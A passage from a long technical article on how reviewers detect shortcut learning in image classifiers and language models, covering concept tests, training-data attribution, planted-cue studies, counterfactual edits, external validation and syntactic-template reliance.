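2. The network processes both sets, and the reviewer records the activity of its neurons at one layer.
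3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of recordings. The direction that leads from the random images to the concept images is the concept vector.
4. For each image of a class, such as "zebra", the reviewer calculates whether a small step along the concept vector would raise the class score.

The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a step towards the concept would raise the model's score for that class. If a step towards "stripes" raises the zebra score in 90 of 100 zebra images, the TCAV score is 0.9. Random directions also produce TCAV scores, so the reviewer repeats the procedure with vectors made from random images to see what scores arise by chance.

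The reviewer has to think of the concept before testing it. In the horse photographs, a reviewer could have tested "text in the corner" only after suspecting that the model relied on it.

### Going back to the training images

Training-data attribution looks for the training examples that most affected a prediction. One approach uses influence functions, which estimate how the error on a test image $z'$ would change if training had given slightly more weight to an example $z$:

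$$I(z, z') = -\nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here $L$ is the model's error on one example, $\nabla L$ is its gradient with respect to the model's weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. Computing $H^{-1}$ for a large network takes a great deal of computation. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is a score that takes less. If it is close to 1, a training step that reduces the error on $z$ will also reduce the error on $z'$, and if it is close to −1, the step will increase the error on $z'$.

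Bacha and George combined this score with a gradient map. They find the training images that matter most for a prediction, then calculate which pixels of those images are responsible. To test the idea, they trained a network to tell sheep from cows, and put a red square in the corner of training images of sheep. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows.

For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the sheep. The test image had no square to highlight. The most influential training images showed sheep with the square, and the new maps highlighted the square.

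They also checked the maps without a planted cue, on 1,000 pairs of training and test images. They kept the 20% of the training image's pixels with the highest scores, blanked out the rest, and trained the network for one more step on the result. The error on the test image fell by 0.078 on average, whereas keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The advantage was no longer statistically clear when they kept 70% of the pixels.

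The reviewer needs the training data, which the buyer of a commercial model may not have. Influence functions worked less well than the cosine score in the experiments, often returning unusual images that had little to do with the test image.

### Models trained without labels

Developers often start from a foundation model, which someone else has trained on a very large collection without labels for any particular task, and add a small classifier of their own. Any shortcut in the foundation model can then pass into every classifier built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such shortcuts. (The journal version is *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).)

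A foundation model without a classifier has no class score to explain, so the researchers instead explained how similarly the model represents two images. They used a version of LRP that traces this similarity back to pairs of regions, one in each image.

The medical example was a classifier for covid-19 on chest X-rays, built on a foundation model called PubMedCLIP. The positive images came from a public collection on GitHub, and the negative ones came mostly from older NIH records, with the rest from the GitHub collection. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It made no mistakes on the NIH images but gave false alarms on 40% of the GitHub test images without covid-19 (10 of 25). The explanations showed that PubMedCLIP treated pairs of covid-19 images as similar because both had text printed on them. Finding this did not require knowing which collection an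 image came from.

The researchers then generated explanations for three general-purpose foundation models and tested classifiers built on them. For comparison, they included a network trained on labels. For trucks, the explanations showed that CLIP used a logo in the corner of garbage-truck photographs, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins used the truck. For fish, all three responded to the people holding the fish or standing nearby. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, on the original photographs and on photographs where the cue no longer helps.

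| Model | Trucks | Trucks, logo on every photo | Fish | Fish, only photos with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

For trucks, the explanations matched the results, since only the model that used the logo lost much accuracy. The match was less clear for fish, where CLIP lost 2.7 points, not much more than the 2.0 points lost by the network trained with labels.

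Kauffmann and colleagues also examined a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which scores a photograph by its distance from the most similar defect-free photographs. Explanations that separated coarse from fine detail showed that part of the score came from very fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths away such detail, the detector missed 26% of defects instead of 4%, an effect that an inspector would hardly expect from better images.

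### Tracing concepts through a vision transformer

All these methods require a person to spot the problem in a set of pictures or think of the concept to test. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) try to automate this step for vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and process them through a series of layers.

They train a second model, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce part of each layer's computation using a large dictionary of features, of which only a few are active at once. A person can usually name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most. The connection between two features, $w_{s \to t}$, can be calculated from the transcoder's weights without any images. But some features have strong connections and are almost never active together, so the researchers multiply each connection by how often both are active:

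$$\hat{w}_{s \to t} = P(a_s > 0 \text{ and } a_t > 0)\; w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the two features. The resulting network of concepts is what they call a concept circuit.

To check that the circuits reflect what the models do, the researchers disabled the ten most important features for each of 50 classes. Accuracy fell from 60% to 22% for CLIP, from 70% to 44% for a transformer trained with labels, and from 76% to 62% for a model called DINO. Disabling random features changed accuracy by at most six percentage points.

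One paper uses images pooled from three datasets to find spurious features, which it identifies as those that strongly affect a model's output for a class but seldom appear in pictures of that class. This method picked out graffiti for the class "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Both findings agree with earlier research. The paper gives no other examples and doesn't report how many spurious features the method finds or how many false alarms it raises.

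The rule is also questionable. It labels a feature "causal" if the feature affects the class and often appears with it. In the NIH chest X-rays, where many images of collapsed lungs show a chest tube, the tube could count as causal. A rare but genuine sign of a disease could count as spurious. Pooling datasets helps only if the misleading cue is less common in the other datasets.

Chen and colleagues also tried to remove a shortcut, using photographs in which waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land. Disabling the features tied to the background raised accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds fell from 98% to 95%. The best alternative they tested, in which a person chooses the concepts to remove, reached 60% on those waterbirds. The researchers knew that the background was the problem and sorted the training images by it, so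 the result shows that the method can remove a known shortcut but doesn't show whether it can discover one.

### When nobody has named the cue

Several user studies found that people struggle to use explanations to detect shortcuts, although demonstrations such as the horse tag suggest that explanations are good at exposing them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tried to resolve this conflict by planting spurious cues in training data. They trained networks to estimate children's bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class.

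The researchers first confirmed that each network had the flaw. They added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often it switched to the cue's class. A network counted as flawed if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

They then compared heatmaps from the two kinds of network, using a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for random images and 1 for identical ones. If heatmaps are reliable, those of a flawed network should highlight the tag and those of a normal network should not. The table shows how similar the heatmaps for tagged images were to an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

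| Method | Bone age, network uses tag | Bone age, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the network used it, but also when the network ignored it. For dogs, there was hardly any difference between the two cases. A reviewer therefore could not have told from a bright tag whether the network relied on it. One possible reason is that a tag has sharp, high-contrast edges, which some heatmaps highlight regardless of what the network has learned. Bacha and George cite a 2018 study in which some heatmaps looked much the same after researchers replaced a network's weights with random ones.

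Adebayo and colleagues also simulated a reviewer who does not know about the cue and looks only at images without it. They compared the heatmaps of flawed and normal networks on such images, reasoning that a reviewer would notice nothing if the two looked alike. For three of the four methods the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or barely above weak by the paper's own rule of thumb, so these scores alone are not enough to conclude that the heatmaps looked alike. It still seems right that the reviewer would miss the flaw, because a heatmap cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the image, and a reviewer usually has no normal copy of the network to compare.

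TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested specifically for them, and it gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. Like the heatmaps, it struggled with the blur even when they tested for it. When the researchers compared TCAV scores only for other concepts, such as clinical ones, they could not distinguish flawed networks from normal ones. Influence functions ranked more images with the cue among the most influential when the network was flawed, but the reviewer still had to know which images to inspect.

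Finally, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned some participants about possible cues and gave the others no warning. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Flawed network, no warning | Normal network, warned | Flawed network, warned |
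|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who were warned and saw TCAV scores rejected the flawed network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning. This may be slightly too harsh, because people who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores did rate the flawed network a point lower than the normal one. But they rated it 3, the middle of the scale, which would probably not stop anyone from using the model.

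### What later work has repaired

Bacha and George's method addresses one of these failures because it can reveal a cue that is absent from the test image. But they added the red square themselves and knew what to look for in the maps. Chen and colleagues do search for cues that nobody has named, but they give only two examples. Neither paper reports a trial with reviewers who did not know the cue, so neither shows whether people would now do better than Adebayo's participants.

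*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general verdict. According to its full title, some post hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It proposes a common score for comparing different types of explanation and, like Adebayo and colleagues, compares explanations of networks with and without the flaw. If a method does well on this test, its explanations contain a trace of the flaw, but a reviewer who has only one network still has to recognise it. Other recent work starts from known cues. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model* (2026), for example, locates shortcuts connected with sensitive attributes that the auditor already has on record.

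Explanation methods can also give false signals. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a shortcut at four rates and measured how strongly several methods scored a fixed list of genuine concepts. As a network came to depend on the shortcut, its accuracy on clean images fell, and the scores for genuine concepts should have fallen too. On photographs of faces, however, those scores rose in one version of PCBM, a method that fits a simple model to concept scores (a correlation of −0.84 with clean accuracy). A reviewer using this version would have mistaken the network's growing dependence on the shortcut for growing reliance on genuine concepts.

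### From an explanation to a hypothesis

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new behaviour. It gives the hypothetical example of a translation model trained on data in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words could represent "doctor", which would mean the model infers gender from a job, or "male", which would be harmless. Every training example fits both readings, but a sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse could distinguish them.

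The same applies to a heatmap. A bright spot on the copyright tag suggests that the classifier uses the tag to recognise horses. If so, covering the tag should lower the horse score, and adding it to a picture of a car should raise it. Either prediction could have been wrong, and the first one was wrong for the deep network. In the horse study, the test of adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari is more convincing than the heatmap that led the researchers to try it.

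A reviewer can therefore record an explanation as a prediction about what will happen when a particular part of the input changes, and then make that change. If the heatmaps show nothing suspicious, the reviewer has no prediction to test and should not count this as a pass, because the model may rely on a cue that is absent from the images inspected or that heatmaps do not show well, such as blur.

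## Testing with altered inputs and data from elsewhere

A reviewer who suspects that a model relies on a cue can test the model on existing cases where the cue points to the wrong answer, or on inputs edited to add or remove the cue. The reviewer can also test it on data from another source, where the cue may not predict the label.

### Cases where the cue and the label disagree

On most examples, a model that uses a shortcut gives the same answers as one that uses the real signal, because the shortcut and the label usually agree. Their answers differ on the exceptions, such as a horse photograph without a copyright tag.

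*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses such exceptions to screen text classifiers. In its main task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). In the training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the hypothesis contains a negation word such as "not" or "never". A model could learn to answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains one. It would then give that answer wrongly for the premise "The museum is closed on Mondays" and the hypothesis "The museum is not open on Mondays".

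The screening test uses examples that contain the cue but do not have the label it usually goes with, and measures how often the model predicts that label. It compares this rate with how often the model predicts the label when the cue is absent.

Suppose 1,100 sentence pairs are not contradictions. Of these, 200 have a negation word in the hypothesis, and the model wrongly calls 60 of them contradictions, or 30%. It makes the same mistake on 90 of the other 900, or 10%. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the reviewer divides it by its standard error, using the overall rate $\bar p = 150/1100 \approx 0.136$:

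$$z = \frac{0.30 - 0.10}{\sqrt{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)\left(\frac{1}{200} + \frac{1}{900}\right)}} \approx 7.5$$

Ravuru and Srivastava use a threshold of 2.33, which $z$ would exceed only about 1% of the time if negation made no difference. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for the result.

But sentences with negation may be harder to understand, so even a model that compares the two sentences properly might make more mistakes on them. The reviewer can partly check this by seeing whether the model also confuses "entailment" and "neutral" more often when there is a negation. If it does, difficulty probably accounts for some of the extra errors.

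The test also needs enough images in which the cue and the label don't match, and a strong shortcut leaves few of them. If a cue matches the label in 99% of 2,000 test images, only 20 images are exceptions. A model that gets 12 of them wrong has an error rate of 60% on the exceptions, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared methods for correcting image classifiers and found that such small groups made validation data unreliable for choosing between models.

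### Removing a cue from text

Editing an example is a more direct test because the reviewer can compare the model's answers on the original and edited versions. UNMASK combines such edits with an automatic search for cues, so reviewers don't have to suspect a particular cue first.

GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, first reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. For the sentence pairs, it proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after the program removed duplicates and faulty code. The program then looked for patterns that predicted a label in one part of the data and again in another, and kept the ten that scored best on a mix of strength, coverage and precision.

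All ten passed the screening test. GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove each pattern while keeping the relation between the two sentences. The code checked that the pattern was gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the label still applied. When an edit failed, GPT-4o received feedback and tried again.

Finally, the program measured how the probability of the associated label $y$ changed between the original example $x$ and the edited one $x'$:

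$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x)$$

A model counts as using a cue if this probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. The p-value estimates how easily chance could produce such a fall.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models from the late 2010s, because earlier research had established which cues each uses. The table shows six of the ten cues. The drops in probability appear to be for BERT.

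| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio in the data | Edited examples | Average fall (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | Uses it | Uses it |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | 11.1 | Uses it | Uses it |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | Uses it | Uses it |
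| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 | Uses it | Not shown |
| Absolutes of opposite meaning in the two sentences | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | 10.1 | Uses it | Not shown |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | Not shown | Not shown |

The edits confirmed that BERT uses nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa six. The paper treats the cue in the last row as one that neither model uses, even though it has the strongest association in the data, but the test was too weak to show this. It had only 27 edited examples and, by the paper's own estimate, a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed. The average fall in probability was also nearly as large as for negation words. RoBERTa provides better evidence that a model can ignore an association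 in its data, because its probabilities fell by less than three points for three cues that BERT used.

Some edits may have changed the relation between the sentences as well as removing the cue. A person checked 50 of the accepted edits and judged that five had shifted the meaning slightly, for example by replacing "never" with "rarely". If a model's probability correctly fell by 60 points on 10% of the edits and stayed the same on the rest, the average fall would be six points, close to some of those in the table. These changes in meaning probably do not explain BERT's results for the three cues that appeared not to affect RoBERTa, because both models were given the same edits. They could explain part of the fall for negation words, where both models' probabilities fell.

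Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the procedure on film reviews, with cues such as "excellent" and "terrible". These words predicted the label well, but removing them moved BERT's predictions by less than one point on average, and none of the 13 cues they could test passed. The edits had to keep the sentiment, for example by replacing "excellent" with "first-rate", so they tested whether BERT depended on particular words, not whether it responded to praise. Eisenstein's replacement of "amazing" with "greasy" changed the sentiment, and any competent model should react to that.

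On a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, both models used all ten cues. Removing religious words lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by about 43 points, and removing terms such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered it by about 66. Only the result for religious words clearly reveals a flaw, because insults help make a comment toxic and mentioning a religion does not.

Many comments contained several cues, which GPT-4o removed together, so these figures are upper limits on the effect of any single cue. With BERT, nine of the ten still passed when GPT-4o removed one cue at a time.

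UNMASK's automatic search found cues that simple word counts missed. The single words most associated with toxicity were all insults, while six of UNMASK's ten cues included words for religious, racial or sexual identity. A full run on the sentence pairs cost less than $10 in language-model fees. But UNMASK can find only patterns that fit in a line of code, which excludes topic and style.

### Swapping parts of an X-ray

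In 2020, many research groups reported networks that could detect covid-19 on chest X-rays. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the groups had published instructions instead of trained models. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, therefore trained networks in the same way and audited them. Their audit is evidence about a common way of building such networks, but it does not show what any particular group's network had learned. The figures below come from the paper's 2020 preprint.

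Heatmaps often highlighted the laterality marker, a letter on the image that marks the patient's left or right side. To test whether the network used it, the researchers took one image with covid-19 and one without, and swapped their markers. In the image without covid-19, the log-odds of covid-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, raising the predicted probability from about one in a million to about 50%. In the image with covid-19, the log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37.

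Pasting anything into an image might change a network's output, so DeGrave and colleagues also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and the reported p-value implies that only four raised the negative image's score more than the marker did.

They also tested the position of the shoulders, which tended to be higher in the covid-19 images. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of an image from a patient without covid-19 raised the log-odds of covid-19 by about 6.5, more than nearly all random patches did. But the predicted probability stayed below 1%, so this change alone did not make the model predict covid-19.

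### Letting software choose the edit

Swapping a marker tests a cue that somebody already suspects. Researchers can look for other cues with a generator, a network that produces altered images. DeGrave and colleagues trained one to make covid-negative X-rays look like covid-positive ones, and vice versa.

The generator changed the laterality markers and the brightness of the image borders. It also made the lungs cloudier, which is a real sign of the disease. The covid-19 networks reliably assigned the altered images to the new class, so they depended on at least some of the altered features. But because the generator made all these changes at once, this test could not measure how much each one mattered.

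In *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, Hackstein and Bender (2025) use a generator to alter an image just enough to make the classifier change its answer. A teacher who knows the subject then labels the altered image. Suppose the classifier switches from "not smiling" to "smiling". The teacher will agree if the generator raised the corners of the mouth, but will keep the old label if it changed only the background. In the second case, the disagreement shows that the classifier relied on a spurious cue. The developers then retrain the classifier on the altered images with the teacher's labels.

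The researchers tried this on photographs of celebrities and on medical images, with few examples of one class in each dataset. They measured the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. With 100 positive and 1,000 negative training images, retraining raised the score from 77.6% to 89.6% for smiling and from 87.8% to 92.0% for the medical images. With 200 positive and 6,000 negative images, retraining left the medical score unchanged at 91.5%.

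The teacher in these experiments was another network, which the researchers had trained on better data, and no human expert took part. Some of the improvement may therefore come from knowledge in the teacher's labels, whether or not the classifier had been using a spurious cue. The paper also does not report how often the teacher and the classifier disagreed, which is the number a reviewer would most want.

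### How edits mislead

Removing a cue may not reveal that a model uses it if the model can rely on another cue instead. Suppose a network predicts pneumonia whenever it detects either a certain hospital's metal token or the way that hospital compresses its images. Removing the token from one of the hospital's images does not change the prediction, because the compression is still there, so a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the network ignores the token. Adding the token to an image from another hospital would reveal the dependence. Removing and inserting a cue can therefore give different results, so both are worth doing.

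Probabilities can also hide an effect when the model is very confident, for the same reason that gradient maps can. In the covid-19 image with the swapped marker, the log-odds fell by 5.63, but the probability fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%. This drop in probability is smaller than the three-point minimum in UNMASK, although the odds against covid-19 rose by a factor of nearly 280. Recording the change in log-odds as well avoids this problem.

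Other edits create inputs that the model has never encountered. Covering a marker with a black rectangle removes the letter, but the network may react to the rectangle. In a patient's record, changing asthma from "yes" to "no" while leaving an asthma inhaler on the medication list creates a combination that may not occur in the training data. The model still produces a prediction, but it may be a poor guide to how the model treats real patients. The reviewer can reduce the problem by changing related entries together, but then the test no longer isolates asthma.

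The reviewer also needs an output that is easy to compare. For this reason, *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which collects spurious cues that mislead models answering questions about images, uses only multiple-choice questions. When a model answers in its own words, a person or another model has to judge whether the answer names the wrong object, which adds another source of error.

### Testing at another hospital

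External validation tests a model on data from elsewhere, and researchers can do it without editing the inputs or suspecting a particular cue. DeGrave and colleagues had two datasets, so they could train a model on each and test it on the other.

Both datasets made it easy for a model to learn shortcuts. In the first, the covid-19 images came from a GitHub collection assembled from scientific papers and websites, while nearly all the others came from the NIH. In the second, all the images came from the Valencia region of Spain, but those with covid-19 came from several hospitals and the rest from a single hospital in a different period. Almost anything that distinguished the sources therefore also predicted the disease. Screening for exceptions to this pattern would have been nearly impossible, because there were few or no covid-19 images from the "healthy" source or healthy images from the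 covid-19 source.

| Training data | AUC on new images from the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub and NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The networks lost roughly half or more of their advantage over guessing. The researchers had expected the Valencia data to be less prone to shortcuts because the images came from one region, but the network trained on them did slightly worse outside that region.

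A drop in performance at a new hospital can have several causes. The patients there may be less ill. Suppose a network detects 95% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones wherever it is used. It will find 86% of all cases at a hospital where 80% are severe, but only about 64% where 30% are severe, even though its detection rate for each kind of case is the same at both. The label may also mean something different at the new hospital, or the images may differ from the training images because of the scanner or the software that processed them.

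DeGrave and colleagues checked some of these explanations. The GitHub images were probably more likely to show visible disease, because many came from scientific papers, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of covid-19, and when they used simpler models. They concluded that shortcuts were the best explanation. The gap alone would not have shown this, since a network without shortcuts can also fail on unfamiliar images, but the marker swaps provide separate evidence.

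### When both hospitals share the cue

The portable scanners at Mount Sinai are an example of a cue that other hospitals may share. Suppose that at two hospitals, staff use one for 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of patients without it. A network that recognises only the scanner ranks 64% of the pairs of sick and healthy patients correctly and 4% wrongly, with 32% tied. Its AUC is

$$0.64 + \tfrac12 \times 0.32 = 0.80$$

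at both hospitals, so external validation shows no drop at all. At a third hospital that uses portable scanners for everyone, the AUC would be 0.5.

DeGrave and colleagues looked for cues shared by both datasets by training networks to predict a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam passed from front to back or back to front. These networks also worked well on images from the other dataset. The researchers argue that such cues may explain some of the covid-19 networks' remaining score on outside data, and conclude that only a minority of those networks' performance came from real signs of covid-19.

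But a cue that a network recognises at a new hospital helps only if it also predicts the disease there. In the Valencia data, 58% of the images in the covid-19 collection were front-to-back, compared with 5% of the others. In the other dataset, front-to-back images were less common in the GitHub covid-19 collection (26%) than among the NIH images (40%). If a network had learned from the Valencia images to associate front-to-back images with covid-19, using this cue would therefore have lowered its score on the other dataset. Shoulder position differed in the same way in both datasets, so it could have raised the outside score. Nobody measured by how much, so "a minority" is a reasonable guess.

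A reviewer choosing an outside dataset should first check how strongly each suspected cue predicts the label there. The most informative dataset is one where the cue is unrelated to the label or related to it in the opposite direction from the training data. DeGrave and Janizek advise in Physics World that every hospital in a future study should contribute images both with and without the disease.

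### Scores within subgroups

If no suitable outside data exist, the reviewer can split the available data by the cue. In the portable-scanner example, the AUC falls from 0.80 overall to 0.5 within each group, as it did for the two pooled hospitals. This works for any recorded cue, provided each group contains enough patients with and without the disease.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) applies the idea to chest drains, the tubes that appear in many X-rays of collapsed lungs. On two large public collections of chest X-rays, models performed worse when the researchers excluded images with drains.

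The shortcut may not explain all of such a fall in accuracy. Doctors may leave a small collapse untreated, so the images without drains probably include more cases that are hard to see. A reviewer could separate the two explanations by asking radiologists to read the same images. If their accuracy falls as much as the network's, the difficulty of the images may be the main reason.

### Changing how much a network encodes

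Patient characteristics such as age are harder to test than a marker or a tube, because nobody can edit a patient's age in an X-ray without changing much else, and because age can be a legitimate reason to expect disease. Networks often encode such characteristics without being trained to. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical images, includes several ways to check for this encoding, but a network can encode a patient's age without using it to make a diagnosis.

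Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, trained many versions of a network that encoded age to different degrees and checked whether the versions that encoded more were less fair. The network had one output for the disease and another for the patient's age. A setting determined how the age output affected training. It could push the network to encode more information about age, push it to discard that information, or have no effect. The researchers trained five networks with each of 25 values of this setting, 125 in all.

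They then measured how well a new predictor could recover age from each network's internal representation. For effusion on chest X-rays, predictions from the ordinary network's representation were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the average age and 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age. They measured fairness by how much the rates of correct detections and false alarms changed with the patient's age.

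To check that the method responds to a shortcut, the researchers dropped some patients from the training data so that age predicted effusion either more or less strongly. The table shows the correlation between the error in recovering age and the model's unfairness. A negative correlation means that networks that encoded less about age tended to be fairer.

| Training data | Average age gap between patients with and without effusion | Correlation | p-value |
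|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced | Largely removed | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The method found a strong shortcut where the researchers had created one and none where they had removed the age difference. The results also show that encoding age is, by itself, weak evidence that a network uses age as a shortcut. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance varied by 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data and by 47% after training on the biased data.

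Brown and colleagues then applied the test to race and enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. Networks that encoded more about race were less fair (a correlation of 0.47), and some that encoded less were fairer and no less accurate. This suggests that information about race was not helping the networks find enlarged hearts.

For acne in a skin-disease model, they concluded that a shortcut did not appear to be the cause of the unfairness. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and its performance varied by up to 53% per decade of age, but the correlation between encoding and unfairness was −0.18 (p = 0.07). Their conclusion is uncertain because this correlation is close to the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut for effusion, and the two results fall on opposite sides of the usual significance threshold of 0.05. A weak shortcut may therefore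 contribute to the acne result, although the model's difficulty with older patients probably has other causes too.

The test can examine only characteristics that someone has recorded. It also requires the training data and enough computing power to train 125 networks, so a reviewer who has only the finished model would have to ask its developers to run the test.

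## Checking language models and reward models

Reviewers of the pneumonia model could list its 46 inputs and ask doctors about each one. A language model, however, accepts any text as input, so a misleading cue might be a word, a grammatical pattern, the length of an answer or the order of two options. The training data is also too large for anyone to read. The OLMo 2 models, for example, learned from 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) before any specialised training. Because the output is also text, the reviewer has to decide what counts as a different answer before testing whether an edit to the input changes the answer.

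Researchers first studied such cues closely in language inference, the premise-and-hypothesis task from the previous section. According to Lee and colleagues, two groups found in 2018 that models could often give the right answer after seeing only one of the two sentences. In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen showed that language inference models also failed on sentence pairs designed so that simple rules about sentence structure give the wrong answer. But in 2022, Srikanth and Rudinger found that models trained on both sentences do not necessarily rely on the one-sentence cues.

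### Sentence patterns and subject areas

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied whether language models rely on syntactic templates, a cue that a person would hardly notice. A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech, such as the adverb, verb, proper noun and participle of "Where is Paris located?" If most geography questions in the training data follow one template and most food questions follow another, a model could use the template to guess what kind of answer to give. To test for this, the researchers wrote each prompt in five versions.

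| Version | Example | Same template? | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Yes | Yes |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | Yes |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Yes | No |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Yes | No |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | No | Yes |

A model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" may be responding to the template or may have memorised that Paris goes with France. To tell which, the researchers also put facts from one subject area into templates from another. A model that has memorised the pairs should still give the same answers after this change, while one that depends on the template should not.

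They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models of three sizes on 21,606 sentences built from facts in Wikipedia, such as a place and its country or a book and its author. Each type of fact had its own template. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when a fact appeared in its own template and when it appeared in a template from another area.

| Version | 1 billion parameters: own / other | 7 billion: own / other | 13 billion: own / other |
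|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93 / 42 | 92 / 51 | 94 / 40 |
| Synonym | 91 / 40 | 91 / 43 | 93 / 42 |
| Antonym | 90 / 41 | 90 / 49 | 93 / 56 |
| Disfluent | 24 / 25 | 22 / 27 | 13 / 24 |
| Paraphrase | 53 / 44 | 75 / 63 | 84 / 50 |

Switching the template roughly halved accuracy on the exact wording, and larger models did no better. Antonyms made almost no difference within a fact's own template, so the models gave the same answer to sentences with opposite meanings. Random words did make a difference, so the Paris example is more extreme than the typical result.

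The researchers kept the wording neutral, writing only that one thing "has a fundamental association" with another. Apart from the subject, the template was therefore the only clue to which fact the sentence called for, and a model could hardly be expected to ignore it. The experiment shows that language models readily learn to use templates, but it does not show how strongly ordinary training data encourage this.

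Shaib and colleagues also tested models as released, using questions and templates from FlanV2, a collection of instructions for training language models. They combined each question with every template, and classed the template as in-domain for that question if the model answered correctly and cross-domain if it didn't. They then tested the other versions. In the task of judging whether a text was positive, negative or neutral, OLMo 2's accuracy on the synonym version was 85% in-domain and 48% cross-domain, and GPT-4o's was 69% and 36%.

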